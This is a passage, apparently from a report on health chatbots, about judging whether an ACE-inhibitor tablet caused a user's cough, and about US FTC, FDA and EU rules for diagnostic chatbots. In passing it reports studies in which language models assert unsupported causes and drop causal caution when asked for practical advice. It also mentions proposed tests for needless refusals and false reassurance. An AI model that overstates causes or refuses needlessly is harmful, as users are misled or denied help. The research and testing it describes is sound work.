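The same figure comes from the relative risk, which is the rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. Here the relative risk is 10 ÷ 3, or 3.33, so the excess share is 1 − 1/3.33, or 70%. This share equals the chance that the tablet caused this user's cough only if two assumptions hold. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes equating these two quantities as a common fallacy.

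The first is that the groups are comparable, both with each other and with the user. Randomisation makes the groups within a trial comparable, but the user may not resemble the people in it. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give an example in which a treatment doubles the overall recovery rate, so at least 50% of recoveries after treatment are due to it. When they split the patients into two types, this lower limit rises to 80% for one type and falls to zero for the other, whose recovery rate the treatment lowers.

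The second assumption is that the drug never prevents a cough. Suppose 3 people in 100 would cough without the drug, and it stops one of them from coughing. Ten people still cough on the drug, but now only 2 of them would have coughed anyway, so the drug caused 8 of the 10 coughs. The trial results would look the same. Without this assumption, 70% is only a lower bound, and the true figure could be as high as 100%. No trial can determine the exact figure, because nobody can observe the same person both taking and not taking the drug at the same time. Tian and Pearl derived the same lower bound in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000).

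The assumption may well be wrong for people with heart failure. In five trials that Na Takuathung and colleagues pooled, heart failure worsened in 8% of patients on an ACE inhibitor and 25% of those on a placebo. Since worsening heart failure can cause coughing, the drug probably prevents some coughs while causing others.

Real trial data can replace the invented rates. *Rate of Cough During Treatment With Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors* (2018) covers 22 placebo-controlled trials with 65,054 patients. Cough occurred in 13.5% of patients on the drug and 8.5% of those on placebo. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor induced cough compared with placebo, and other antihypertensives*, excluded people who already had a cough or a history of asthma. The table gives the excess share from each analysis. For the last four rows, this share is calculated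 from the relative risk.

| Analysis | Patients or drug | Excess share |
|---|---|---|
| *Rate of Cough During Treatment With Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors* | All patients | 37% |
| Same | High blood pressure | 85% |
| Same | Heart failure | 29% |
| Na Takuathung and colleagues | All patients | 62% |
| Same | Enalapril only | 19% |
| Same | Perindopril only | 76% |
| Hu and colleagues | No earlier cough or asthma | 55% |

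The user in the running example takes the tablet for high blood pressure, so 85% is the closest match, but a chatbot shouldn't quote it because the analyses differ too much, even on whether the choice of drug matters. Na Takuathung and colleagues found large differences between ACE inhibitors, whereas Hu and colleagues concluded that all of them carry a similar risk. Trial participants also differ from people who write to a chatbot, who may have a winter cold. The figures support "probably" for a user with high blood pressure whose cough began after the first tablet and has no other obvious explanation, but not for someone with heart failure.

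Dawid and colleagues point out that causes can overlap, so their separate probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Even if the tablet has a 70% probability of being a cause, the probabilities of the other causes can total more than 30%. For example, a cold might have irritated the user's throat and the tablet might have kept it irritated, and the user might not have coughed without both. "The tablet is probably a cause" is therefore more accurate than "the tablet is probably the cause", and it makes the user more likely to mention the cold.

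Trials provide much more direct evidence about what will happen if the user changes tablets than about what caused this user's cough. Hu and colleagues found that cough occurred 3.2 times as often with ACE inhibitors as with angiotensin receptor blockers, another type of blood-pressure drug. A chatbot can tell the user that people taking angiotensin receptor blockers cough less and suggest asking the prescriber about them, without deciding what caused the cough. The decision to switch belongs to the prescriber because, according to Hu and colleagues, ACE inhibitors prevent more deaths.

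### Timing, other causes and stopping the tablet

A few facts about the user, sometimes just one, can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 100 people coughed while taking the drug, and the drug caused the cough in 70 of them. Suppose also that 7 of those 70 had a recent cold, compared with 20 of the other 30. The drug then caused the cough in 7 of the 27 people who had a cold (26%) and in 63 of the 73 who did not (86%).

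Stopping the tablet provides less evidence about the cause than the user might expect, because many coughs go away by themselves. Suppose 100 people have a cough while taking the tablet, and the drug is the cause in 70 of them. If 80% of the drug coughs and half of the others clear up after the tablet is stopped, 71 people get better, and the drug was responsible in 56 of them. The estimated probability that the drug was the cause rises only from 70% to 79%. Restarting the tablet is more informative. If the cough returns in 90% of the 56 and 20% of the other 15, the estimate reaches 94% for the people whose cough returns. A prescriber should supervise both steps, since they can substitute another drug, set the waiting time and control the user's blood pressure.

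Drug safety specialists make such judgements with standard checklists. One is the Naranjo scale, which LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury, gives in full. It has ten questions, and the total score ranges from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the drug is rated a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The score for the running example adds up as follows.

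| What is known about the cough | Points | Running total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources list cough as a reaction to the drug | +1 | 1 | Possible |
| It began after the first tablet | +2 | 3 | Possible |
| A full evaluation has excluded other causes | +2 | 5 | Probable |
| It improved when the prescriber stopped the tablet | +1 | 6 | Probable |
| It came back when the user restarted the tablet | +2 | 8 | Probable |
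| A clinician observed it directly | +1 | 9 | Definite |

If the cough began before the first tablet, the second row scores −1 instead of +2, the total is 0 and the drug is a doubtful cause. If the user has had a cold that could explain the cough, the third row scores −1 and the total is 2. A chatbot can ask about both in its first reply. It can't award the two points for excluding other causes, because that requires a systematic evaluation, and a user answering "no" to four questions isn't one. On this scale, a chatbot that has only talked to the user should normally rate the drug as no more than a "possible" cause.

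That is more cautious than the trial figures, which support "probably" once the timing is clear. The two can differ because the points aren't percentages. Naranjo and colleagues designed the scale for trials of new medicines, and it gives one point to every known reaction, however common. A maker that uses the categories to choose between "could be" and "probably" should check them against outcomes, as with any other measure of confidence.

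In the WHO-UMC system, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed with national drug-safety centres, an assessor picks a category instead of adding up points. The choice depends on the timing, other explanations, and what happened when the patient stopped and restarted the drug. "Possible" means that the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. "Probable" requires that other causes are unlikely and that the event responded plausibly when the patient stopped the drug. "Conditional" is for cases that need more data, and it fits the user's first message best. "Certain" is very hard to reach. It requires a specific disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, so an ordinary cough might not qualify even if it returned when the patient restarted the tablet.

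Neither method is a gold standard. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says no such system gives a precise and reliable estimate of likelihood. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* cites a review that found 34 such methods, and notes that experts haven't agreed on which is best. In a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, cited by LiverTox, two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed in only 45% of cases. The checklists are still useful to chatbot developers because they list the facts a causal claim depends on, and software can check whether the chatbot has asked for them.

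### How well models judge causes

Language models can apply these categories fairly well when someone has already assembled the facts. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and smaller versions of each on 55 cases from the US database of side-effect reports. Three experts had classified each of the 337 drug-event pairs in these cases, and 58% to 80% of the models' answers matched theirs, depending on the model and the prompt.

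Those figures are less impressive than they look. The experts rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the worst combination of model and prompt. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones, the best combination scored about 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for "certain", "probable" and "unlikely", but 0.29 for "possible". The cough belongs in the "possible" category until someone has looked into other causes, so the models were weakest on the kind of case that users bring to consumer chatbots most often.

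Small models also have trouble judging whether something other than the drug could have caused a reaction. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a model with 1.1 billion parameters answered the Naranjo questions for real reports. It agreed with human assessors more than 90% of the time on questions such as whether the reaction returned when the patient restarted the drug, but it agreed least often on whether there was another possible cause.

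Other researchers have tested whether models infer causes that the data don't support. In a contingency task, a person or model is told how often people recover with and without a remedy. If 80 of 100 people recover with it and 40 of 50 without it, the rate is 80% either way, and the remedy has made no difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) reports that all three models tested inferred a causal link in healthcare scenarios where the information did not support one.

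People make this mistake too, but models may make it more often. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models inferred unsupported relationships more often than human participants in three kinds of task. In two of them, the models tended to treat more evidence as stronger evidence. In the remedy example, a model that did this would be swayed by the 80 recoveries and neglect the comparison. A chatbot could make the same mistake if a user describes ten bad nights after ten late coffees and never mentions the nights without coffee.

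How cautious a model is also depends on what the user asks for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't establish a cause. The models held back from a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. A follow-up prompt to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate to between 71% and 100%.

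Okumura concludes that the models had the ability but didn't use it when someone wanted advice. That matters for health because someone who asks "what's wrong, and is it the tablet?" wants practical help. However, the scenarios were about companies adopting AI, and the definition of caution was demanding. An answer was supposed to admit that the evidence was too weak, name other possible explanations for the correlation, and propose a way to check. A short, sensible reply could fail to meet that definition without asserting a cause.

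The follow-up question is easy to add to a product as a hidden second step before the user sees the reply. But holding back was the right answer in every one of Okumura's scenarios, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the question also makes models withdraw well-supported causal claims. A tester should therefore check that the model keeps "probably" after the second step when the cough stopped after the patient came off the tablet and returned after they restarted it.

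### Explanations from wearable data

The problem is harder for assistants connected to a watch or ring, because their thousands of measurements of sleep, heart rate and sometimes mood all come from one person, whose habits nobody assigned at random. Suppose the user with the cough also wears a sleep tracker, and the assistant says, "Your new tablet is cutting your sleep by 20 minutes." Even if the tracker is right about the 20 minutes, the cough, the cold that caused it or worry about both could be waking the user. The user started the tablet only once, so 21 nights before and 21 nights after amount to a single comparison, which can't separate the tablet's effect from that of anything else that changed that week.

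Habits that start and stop allow more comparisons, but they coincide with other changes. Late drinks fall on weekends, when people also go to bed later. Causation can also run in reverse, as when a bad night leads to more coffee the next day. Users also tend to try a remedy after an unusually bad week, and the following week would probably have been better without it.

Ordinary variation is a problem even without these biases. Suppose a person's sleep typically varies by about an hour from night to night, and late coffee shortens it by 20 minutes. With 14 coffee nights and 14 nights without, the measured difference could easily be anywhere from a loss of 64 minutes to a gain of 24. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the user would need about 140 nights with coffee and 140 without. Detecting a one-hour effect would take only about 16 of each, so a month of data is enough to detect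 large effects but not the small ones that such assistants usually comment on.

An assistant that looks for many patterns will also find false ones. If it compares 10 habits with 5 measurements, it makes 50 comparisons. With the usual 5% significance threshold and no real effects, it would find two or three apparent links on average, and the chance of finding at least one is 92% if the comparisons are independent.

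A self-experiment can give better evidence, and the criteria that FTC staff apply to clinical trials fit it well. The user picks one safe habit and one measurement beforehand, such as coffee after lunch and total sleep. The user tosses a coin to decide which days include coffee, so that weekends and bad moods fall in both conditions. If the effect could last into the next day, the user leaves a wash-out period between conditions. Someone else can prepare regular or decaffeinated coffee without saying which it is. This is especially important when measuring mood, because people's expectations affect how they rate it. The user then counts every night, including those that don't fit what they expected. Prescribed medicines are not suitable for this, and an assistant should never suggest skipping a blood-pressure tablet on random days.

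Without such an experiment, the assistant should report the pattern and what could explain it: "You slept 25 minutes less after late coffee this month. Most of those nights were weekends, so I can't tell whether the coffee was the reason." It could then offer to set up the coin tosses.

### Causal claims in US advertising law

Under the US FTC Act, a company must have adequate support for any objective claim, including a causal one, before it runs an advertisement. In their guidance, FTC staff say that claims of health benefits generally need support from randomised controlled trials in people. An advertiser that has only a survey linking its supplement to better memory can't say that the supplement improves memory, or imply it with a picture or a product name. The guidance is the staff's reading of the law and isn't binding in itself. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group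 for supplement makers, disputes in its *Petition to Clarify Certain Aspects of Health Products Compliance Guidance* that companies always need such trials before claiming a health benefit.

The same law covers a maker's claims about its chatbot. A maker that advertises "Find out what's really causing your cough" is claiming that the product can identify causes, so it needs evidence that the product does. A survey of satisfied users wouldn't be enough. Small print saying that the product doesn't diagnose wouldn't be enough either, because a disclaimer can't contradict the main claim. The FTC staff give the example of an acne app whose developer promised better skin in the description and then added that the app was "for entertainment purposes only".

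Most of the chatbot's own answers aren't clearly advertising. The guidance defines advertising broadly, but the claim must still be promotional, meaning that a marketer makes it to increase interest in its products. If a chatbot says a supplement will cure the user's cough, and the chatbot's maker sells the supplement or takes money to recommend it, the reply looks like advertising and probably needs the same support. "The tablet caused your cough" doesn't promote anything, so the advertising standard doesn't obviously apply, however weak the evidence.

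The FTC's wider mandate covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency might argue that selling a service that routinely invents causes is one. Such a case would concern the service as a whole and what customers were led to expect from it, rather than set a rule for when a chatbot may write "caused". The guidance deals with causal wording only as part of the support for health claims in marketing, so a maker that wants a rule for ordinary replies has to write its own.

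## When a diagnosing chatbot is a medical device

A company that advertises that its chatbot can find the cause of a cough needs evidence for that claim under advertising law. The advertisement can also make the chatbot a medical device, which the company can sell only if it meets device safety rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces those rules. Device status depends mostly on intended use, the purpose a maker gives its product, so one chatbot can be a medical device while another that runs on the same model is not.

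### How US law decides

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends first on the definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. As the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) summarises it, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Accuracy doesn't matter at this step, so a chatbot intended to diagnose coughs is a device even if it diagnoses them badly.

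The second step is to establish the intended use. Under FDA regulations, the evidence includes labels, advertisements, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A sentence in the terms of service also counts as evidence, but the FDA can weigh it against everything else.

The third step is to check the exemption for decision-support software, which Congress created in 2016. Software has to meet four conditions:

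1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot for patients fails the third condition, however well it explains its reasoning. The tool may be exempt if a pharmacist types in the message about the cough, but not if the patient does.

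The fourth step covers general wellness software, which Congress also excluded if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's wellness policy extends similar treatment to some low-risk products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of chronic illness. An app that suggests drinking less coffee to sleep better fits this category, but one that explains a new cough in someone taking a blood-pressure drug doesn't, because the question is about a symptom and a medicine.

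The FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, a practice called enforcement discretion. Its policy on device software and mobile apps applies this discretion to tools that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. It also applies it to questionnaires that recommend a suitable type of health care facility. Such tools may still legally be devices, and the FDA can later decide to enforce the rules for them.

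If a product fits none of these exceptions, its maker has to meet the requirements for the product's risk class. The classes run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route instead, and most class III devices need full premarket approval.

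### What changed on January 6, 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on general wellness on the same day. Previously, software that gave a professional one specific recommendation, rather than a set of options, was generally not exempt. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* explains that the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. The FDA also clarified that summarising medical information does not by itself make a tool fail the second condition.

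Mondaq gives the example of software that proposes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. The software can base the plan on the diagnosis and the patient's other conditions, age, sex and preferences, provided that a health care provider reviews, revises and finalises it. The enforcement discretion no longer applies if the software also analyses the patient's brain scans.

The change could help a tool for prescribers. If a patient has a confirmed ACE-inhibitor cough and switching to one other type of drug is the only appropriate option, the software can now propose that switch alone, without adding unsuitable alternatives to make a list. The change doesn't help a chatbot that proposes the same switch to the patient. The restriction to professionals is in the statute, so the FDA couldn't remove it by revising guidance.

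The new wellness policy, which is more relevant to consumers, gives makers of watches and rings more freedom to report estimates of measurements such as blood pressure, as long as they present the readings as wellness information and not as a diagnosis. An assistant connected to a watch could therefore report a trend without becoming a medical device, but it probably couldn't name hypertension as the reason.

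### The five replies under US law

The FDA assesses a product and its intended use, not individual replies, so the table assumes the maker designed its chatbot to give patients this kind of reply.

| Reply to the message about the cough | Probable position in the United States |
|---|---|
| General information about ACE inhibitors | Not a device, much like a reference book |
| List of possible explanations | May be a device, but resembles the symptom checklists for which the FDA uses enforcement discretion |
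| Advice on urgency | The same, if it resembles the questionnaires that recommend a type of facility |
| "This is probably an ACE-inhibitor cough" | A device, with no exemption for professionals' tools |
| "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough. The tablet caused it" | A device, with no exemption for professionals' tools |

Adding "probably" makes the fourth reply better calibrated than the fifth, but both tell a patient what condition they have. The second and third rows are less certain than they look, because the FDA wrote its policy on symptom checklists with fixed questions in mind, whereas a language model accepts any message and can answer in any form.

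Advertising can also override the table. A company that sells an app called "Cough Detective" and promises that it will find out what is wrong has given the app a diagnostic purpose, even if the app only produces a cautious list. A general chatbot doesn't become a device by telling one user "you have an ACE-inhibitor cough," but a pattern of such replies would be evidence about its design.

### The dispute over disclaimed purpose

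OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, has published an essay arguing that the product is an unregulated medical device.

There is a good legal case that ChatGPT Health is a medical device, even with a disclaimer in its terms of service. A product's design is evidence of its intended use, and ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records and ask about their own results and symptoms. A user who describes a cough and gets a probable cause has received help with diagnosis. If a disclaimer could cancel the evidence from a product's design, any maker could avoid device law by adding one.

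A serious argument on OpenAI's side is that the company presents the product as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments, and explaining a result to someone isn't necessarily diagnosing them. People also use search engines to diagnose themselves, and few would call a search engine a medical device. FDA regulations don't treat a company as intending a new use for an authorised device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. That protection doesn't clearly extend to a chatbot that hasn't been authorised, but the same principle supports judging makers by their own actions rather than their users'.

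The reply is stronger for ordinary ChatGPT than for ChatGPT Health. Ordinary ChatGPT also answers questions about cooking and tax, whereas OpenAI built and named ChatGPT Health for health questions. How OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Health should therefore matter more than the disclaimer. A maker that wants to rely on a disclaimer should make sure its advertisements, example questions and default replies are consistent with it, and a buyer can check all three.

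Experiments on outputs can help with this dispute, though they can't settle it. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3 would give the kind of decision support that makes software a device. Both readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios, although the prompts were based on the FDA's criteria for staying outside device regulation. The models are now old, and output alone doesn't establish what a maker intended. But a maker can't safely rely on system instructions alone when telling a regulator that its product stays within the exemption, and needs to test the replies.

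### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Makers don't have to follow the paper and can't claim to comply with it.

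The FDA's discussion paper also leaves the dispute over ChatGPT Health unresolved. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA gives no guidance on which generative functions are devices. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) nonetheless advises companies that have concluded their tools fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider, especially if patients use them. That is prudent advice from a law firm, but it goes beyond anything the FDA has decided.

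For products that are medical devices, the FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It describes four levels of independence: giving information that doesn't direct the user, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples of how the axes combine. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on a dose of long-acting insulin, is high even though the chatbot only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

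The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make directive advice less directive, though Hall Render reports this more tentatively than Innolitics does. These points concern the risk of a product that is already a device and leave open whether a disclaimer can keep a product from being one.

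The FDA may give extra weight to patient-facing tools because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The Oxford trial's results support that concern. The FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end up giving instructions.

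The replies about the cough are hard to place on the grid. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA counts assigning a clinical diagnosis as taking an action, alongside prescribing. It isn't clear whether that covers only entering a diagnosis in a patient's record or also telling a user "you have an ACE-inhibitor cough". If it covers only the record, the flat diagnosis could rank below "call an ambulance if your tongue swells", which plainly directs an action.

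The second difficulty is that advice on urgency would rank high on the grid, even though it is often the most useful part of a reply. A maker might remove emergency warnings to lower its product's rank. The FDA could prevent this by treating false reassurance and missing warnings as consequences of relying on the product. The paper is compatible with that approach because the FDA counts both under-escalation and over-escalation as harmful.

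### The ten proposed tests

The FDA would have makers test a product in two stages before sale. The first, benchmarking, uses large numbers of written or simulated cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose those that suit the product's purpose and risk. The right-hand column applies each element to the running example.

| Element | What it covers | A possible check for the cough |
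|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to escalate, false reassurance, and sending too many or too few people for care | The user mentions a swollen tongue only in the fourth message |
| Keeping within scope | Pressure and manipulation by users, and needless refusals | The user asks for a "best guess" three times, then asks what an ACE inhibitor is |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence, especially on contested or outdated information | The chatbot says "I'm not sure" until it knows when the cough began |
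| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, interactions and special groups | It knows which replacement drugs could be unsuitable |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and settling on an answer too early | It asks about a recent cold before it blames the tablet |
| Numerical analysis | Doses, units and implausible values | It questions a blood pressure of 1,300 over 80 |
| Communication | Health literacy, empathy and over-reliance | Lay readers understand that they should keep taking the tablet |
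| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The advice stays the same in 20 runs |
| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects and literacy | It does equally well with users who write limited English |
| Agentic skills | Planning, tool errors and human approval | It doesn't cancel a repeat prescription by itself |

The third element is the most relevant here because it treats false confidence as a safety failure in itself. The second element's test for needless refusals should prevent a maker from passing with a chatbot that answers vaguely or not at all.

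How much the calibration test would achieve depends on details the FDA hasn't decided. According to Hall Render, makers would set their own scoring methods and pass marks in advance. Since a model's measured calibration error depends heavily on how testers obtain its confidence, a maker could choose the method that makes its product look best calibrated. Shared tests would make products easier to compare, and the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could run them or maintain the cases. One weakness of public test cases is that they may already be in a model's training data.

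Two of the FDA's conditions would correct common faults in earlier studies. The maker would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying model. Whoever grades the answers, whether a person or a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the underlying model's developer.

### From test cases to patients

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. In rising order of rigour, they are:

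- scoring the product on stored messages from real patients
- running it in a clinic with its answers hidden
- having trained actors consult it
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- running a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

The FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every product.

For a consumer chatbot, the less rigorous forms of testing would miss the main problem found in the Oxford trial. Tests that use stored messages and hidden answers can't show what users do with advice, because no user acts on it. Tests with actors or clinicians would miss it too, because actors follow a script and clinicians already know what "keep taking the tablet unless your lips swell" means. To show that its product helps lay people, a maker needs lay people to use it and decide what to do, so the FDA's most rigorous form of testing is the right one for chatbots that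 discuss causes with patients.

Rare failures are another reason for caution. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmarking, clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations and checks for falling performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through the regulatory process, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

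Suppose a hypothetical chatbot misses a dangerous reaction in one of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations before launch would have only a 26% chance of revealing the fault. After launch, a million conversations a week would contain about 100 such failures. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1,000 conversations a week would find a failure about once every ten weeks, after about 1,000 users had received the bad reply. Monitoring can replace some testing only if reviewers concentrate on risky conversations, such as those that mention swelling or breathlessness, and the company can correct the product quickly.

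The trade may also be hard to make in practice. Lenz (2026), a device-regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered similar flexibility before but been reluctant to use it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, whereas the proposed testing before sale fits existing processes.

Most health apps use a model from another company, and that company can change it without the app maker's agreement. An update might make the replies about the cough more confident but no more accurate. The FDA suggests a voluntary confidential file in which the model's developer would describe its training data, known failures, safeguards and plans for updates. App makers could refer to the file with permission but would still have to prove that their own product was safe. Since model developers have little incentive to disclose such details, the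 FDA asks what would make the scheme useful.

### Approving a chatbot like a clinician

FDA describes the two-stage assessment as inspired by how physicians train and qualify. Innolitics reports that the paper cites, among other proposals, a licensing framework for clinical AI by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. The comparison is appealing because testing cannot cover every patient a doctor will meet or every message a chatbot will receive, so assessors have to sample important skills and then watch performance in practice.

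The comparison with doctors is weaker where it treats one skill as evidence of another. Someone who passes a medical exam has also spent years talking to patients. In the Oxford trial, the chatbots' exam scores poorly predicted how well their users did. A chatbot's abilities can also change overnight when its developer changes the model, unlike a doctor's. A competence test for chatbots should therefore cover each task separately, including conversations with lay users, and the developer should repeat it after important changes.

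Lenz considers much of the approach a new name for verification and validation, the checks device makers already carry out. She points out a more basic gap: the FDA doesn't explain how a maker should specify acceptable performance for a product whose outputs vary. In the cough example, someone has to decide whether "it may be the tablet" is an acceptable answer before anyone can count how often the chatbot gives it.

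The FDA regulates products, while US states license the people who practise medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Passing the FDA's tests would make a chatbot an authorised product but would not license it as a doctor. Some physicians want to preserve that distinction. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' organisation (AMA (2026)), called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

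### The comments

The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes and accepts that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. But it wants the FDA to state what does make an output directive, with worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same position.

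It also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier simply because patients use them. In its view, a tool that collects information for a later appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the appointment taking place before the user acts. If the chatbot tells the user that the tablet is probably causing the cough and suggests raising it at the next visit, the user may stop taking the tablet that evening.

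The Chamber prefers test evidence about specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which could suggest that a system has human-like general ability. The lesson of the Oxford trial is similar. The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries on the grid, because makers would design their products around them instead of the risks. For example, a maker might replace "you have" with "this is typically" to reach an easier category, even though users understand both phrases the same way.

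Health care providers are more concerned with who bears responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is even stronger for consumer chatbots, which people use without a clinician involved. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, which most sides could accept as an aim.

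Part of the disagreement predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the responses to an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways.

The FDA may take a long time to choose between them. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described a policy that the agency planned to develop. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products.

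Those decisions offer little precedent for chatbots so far. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a narrow product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Both could be right if generative AI handles only UpDoc's conversation and its medical decisions follow the fixed protocol that Innolitics describes. Neither suggests that the FDA has authorised a chatbot to diagnose whatever symptoms a member of the public describes.

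### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. That intention is judged by what the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. EU guidance adds that the software must do more than store or look up information, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. An app that analyses one user's cough to suggest a cause would meet this definition, but software that gives general information about ACE inhibitors normally would not.

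Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the software's class. If people use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before sale.

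Rule 11 is demanding for a chatbot that accepts any symptom. The cough in the message looks minor, but heart failure could be the cause, and the same tablet can also cause fatal swelling. A maker that intends its product to diagnose all coughs would struggle to justify class IIa. The maker could narrow the intended purpose, for instance by excluding anyone with breathlessness or swelling, but the product would then have to detect those users reliably and send them for care.

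The AI Act adds a second set of rules for high-risk AI systems. These include any AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside assessment. A diagnostic chatbot in class IIa or above must therefore also meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The notified body can check both sets of requirements in one procedure. A general chatbot with no medical purpose doesn't become high-risk by this route, so the dispute over disclaimed purpose matters in Europe too. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

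The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, and the AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies from August 2, 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the start date for its high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028, so a maker should check the current text before planning a launch.

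In December 2025, the Commission proposed larger changes to device law that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products. The Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, though the Commission could add equivalent requirements to device law. The proposal would also revise Rule 11, which could put some software in a lower risk class. Supporters see the changes as removing duplicate rules, but diagnostic chatbots could face weaker outside checks on accuracy and oversight, depending on what replaces the high-risk requirements.

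### The United Kingdom

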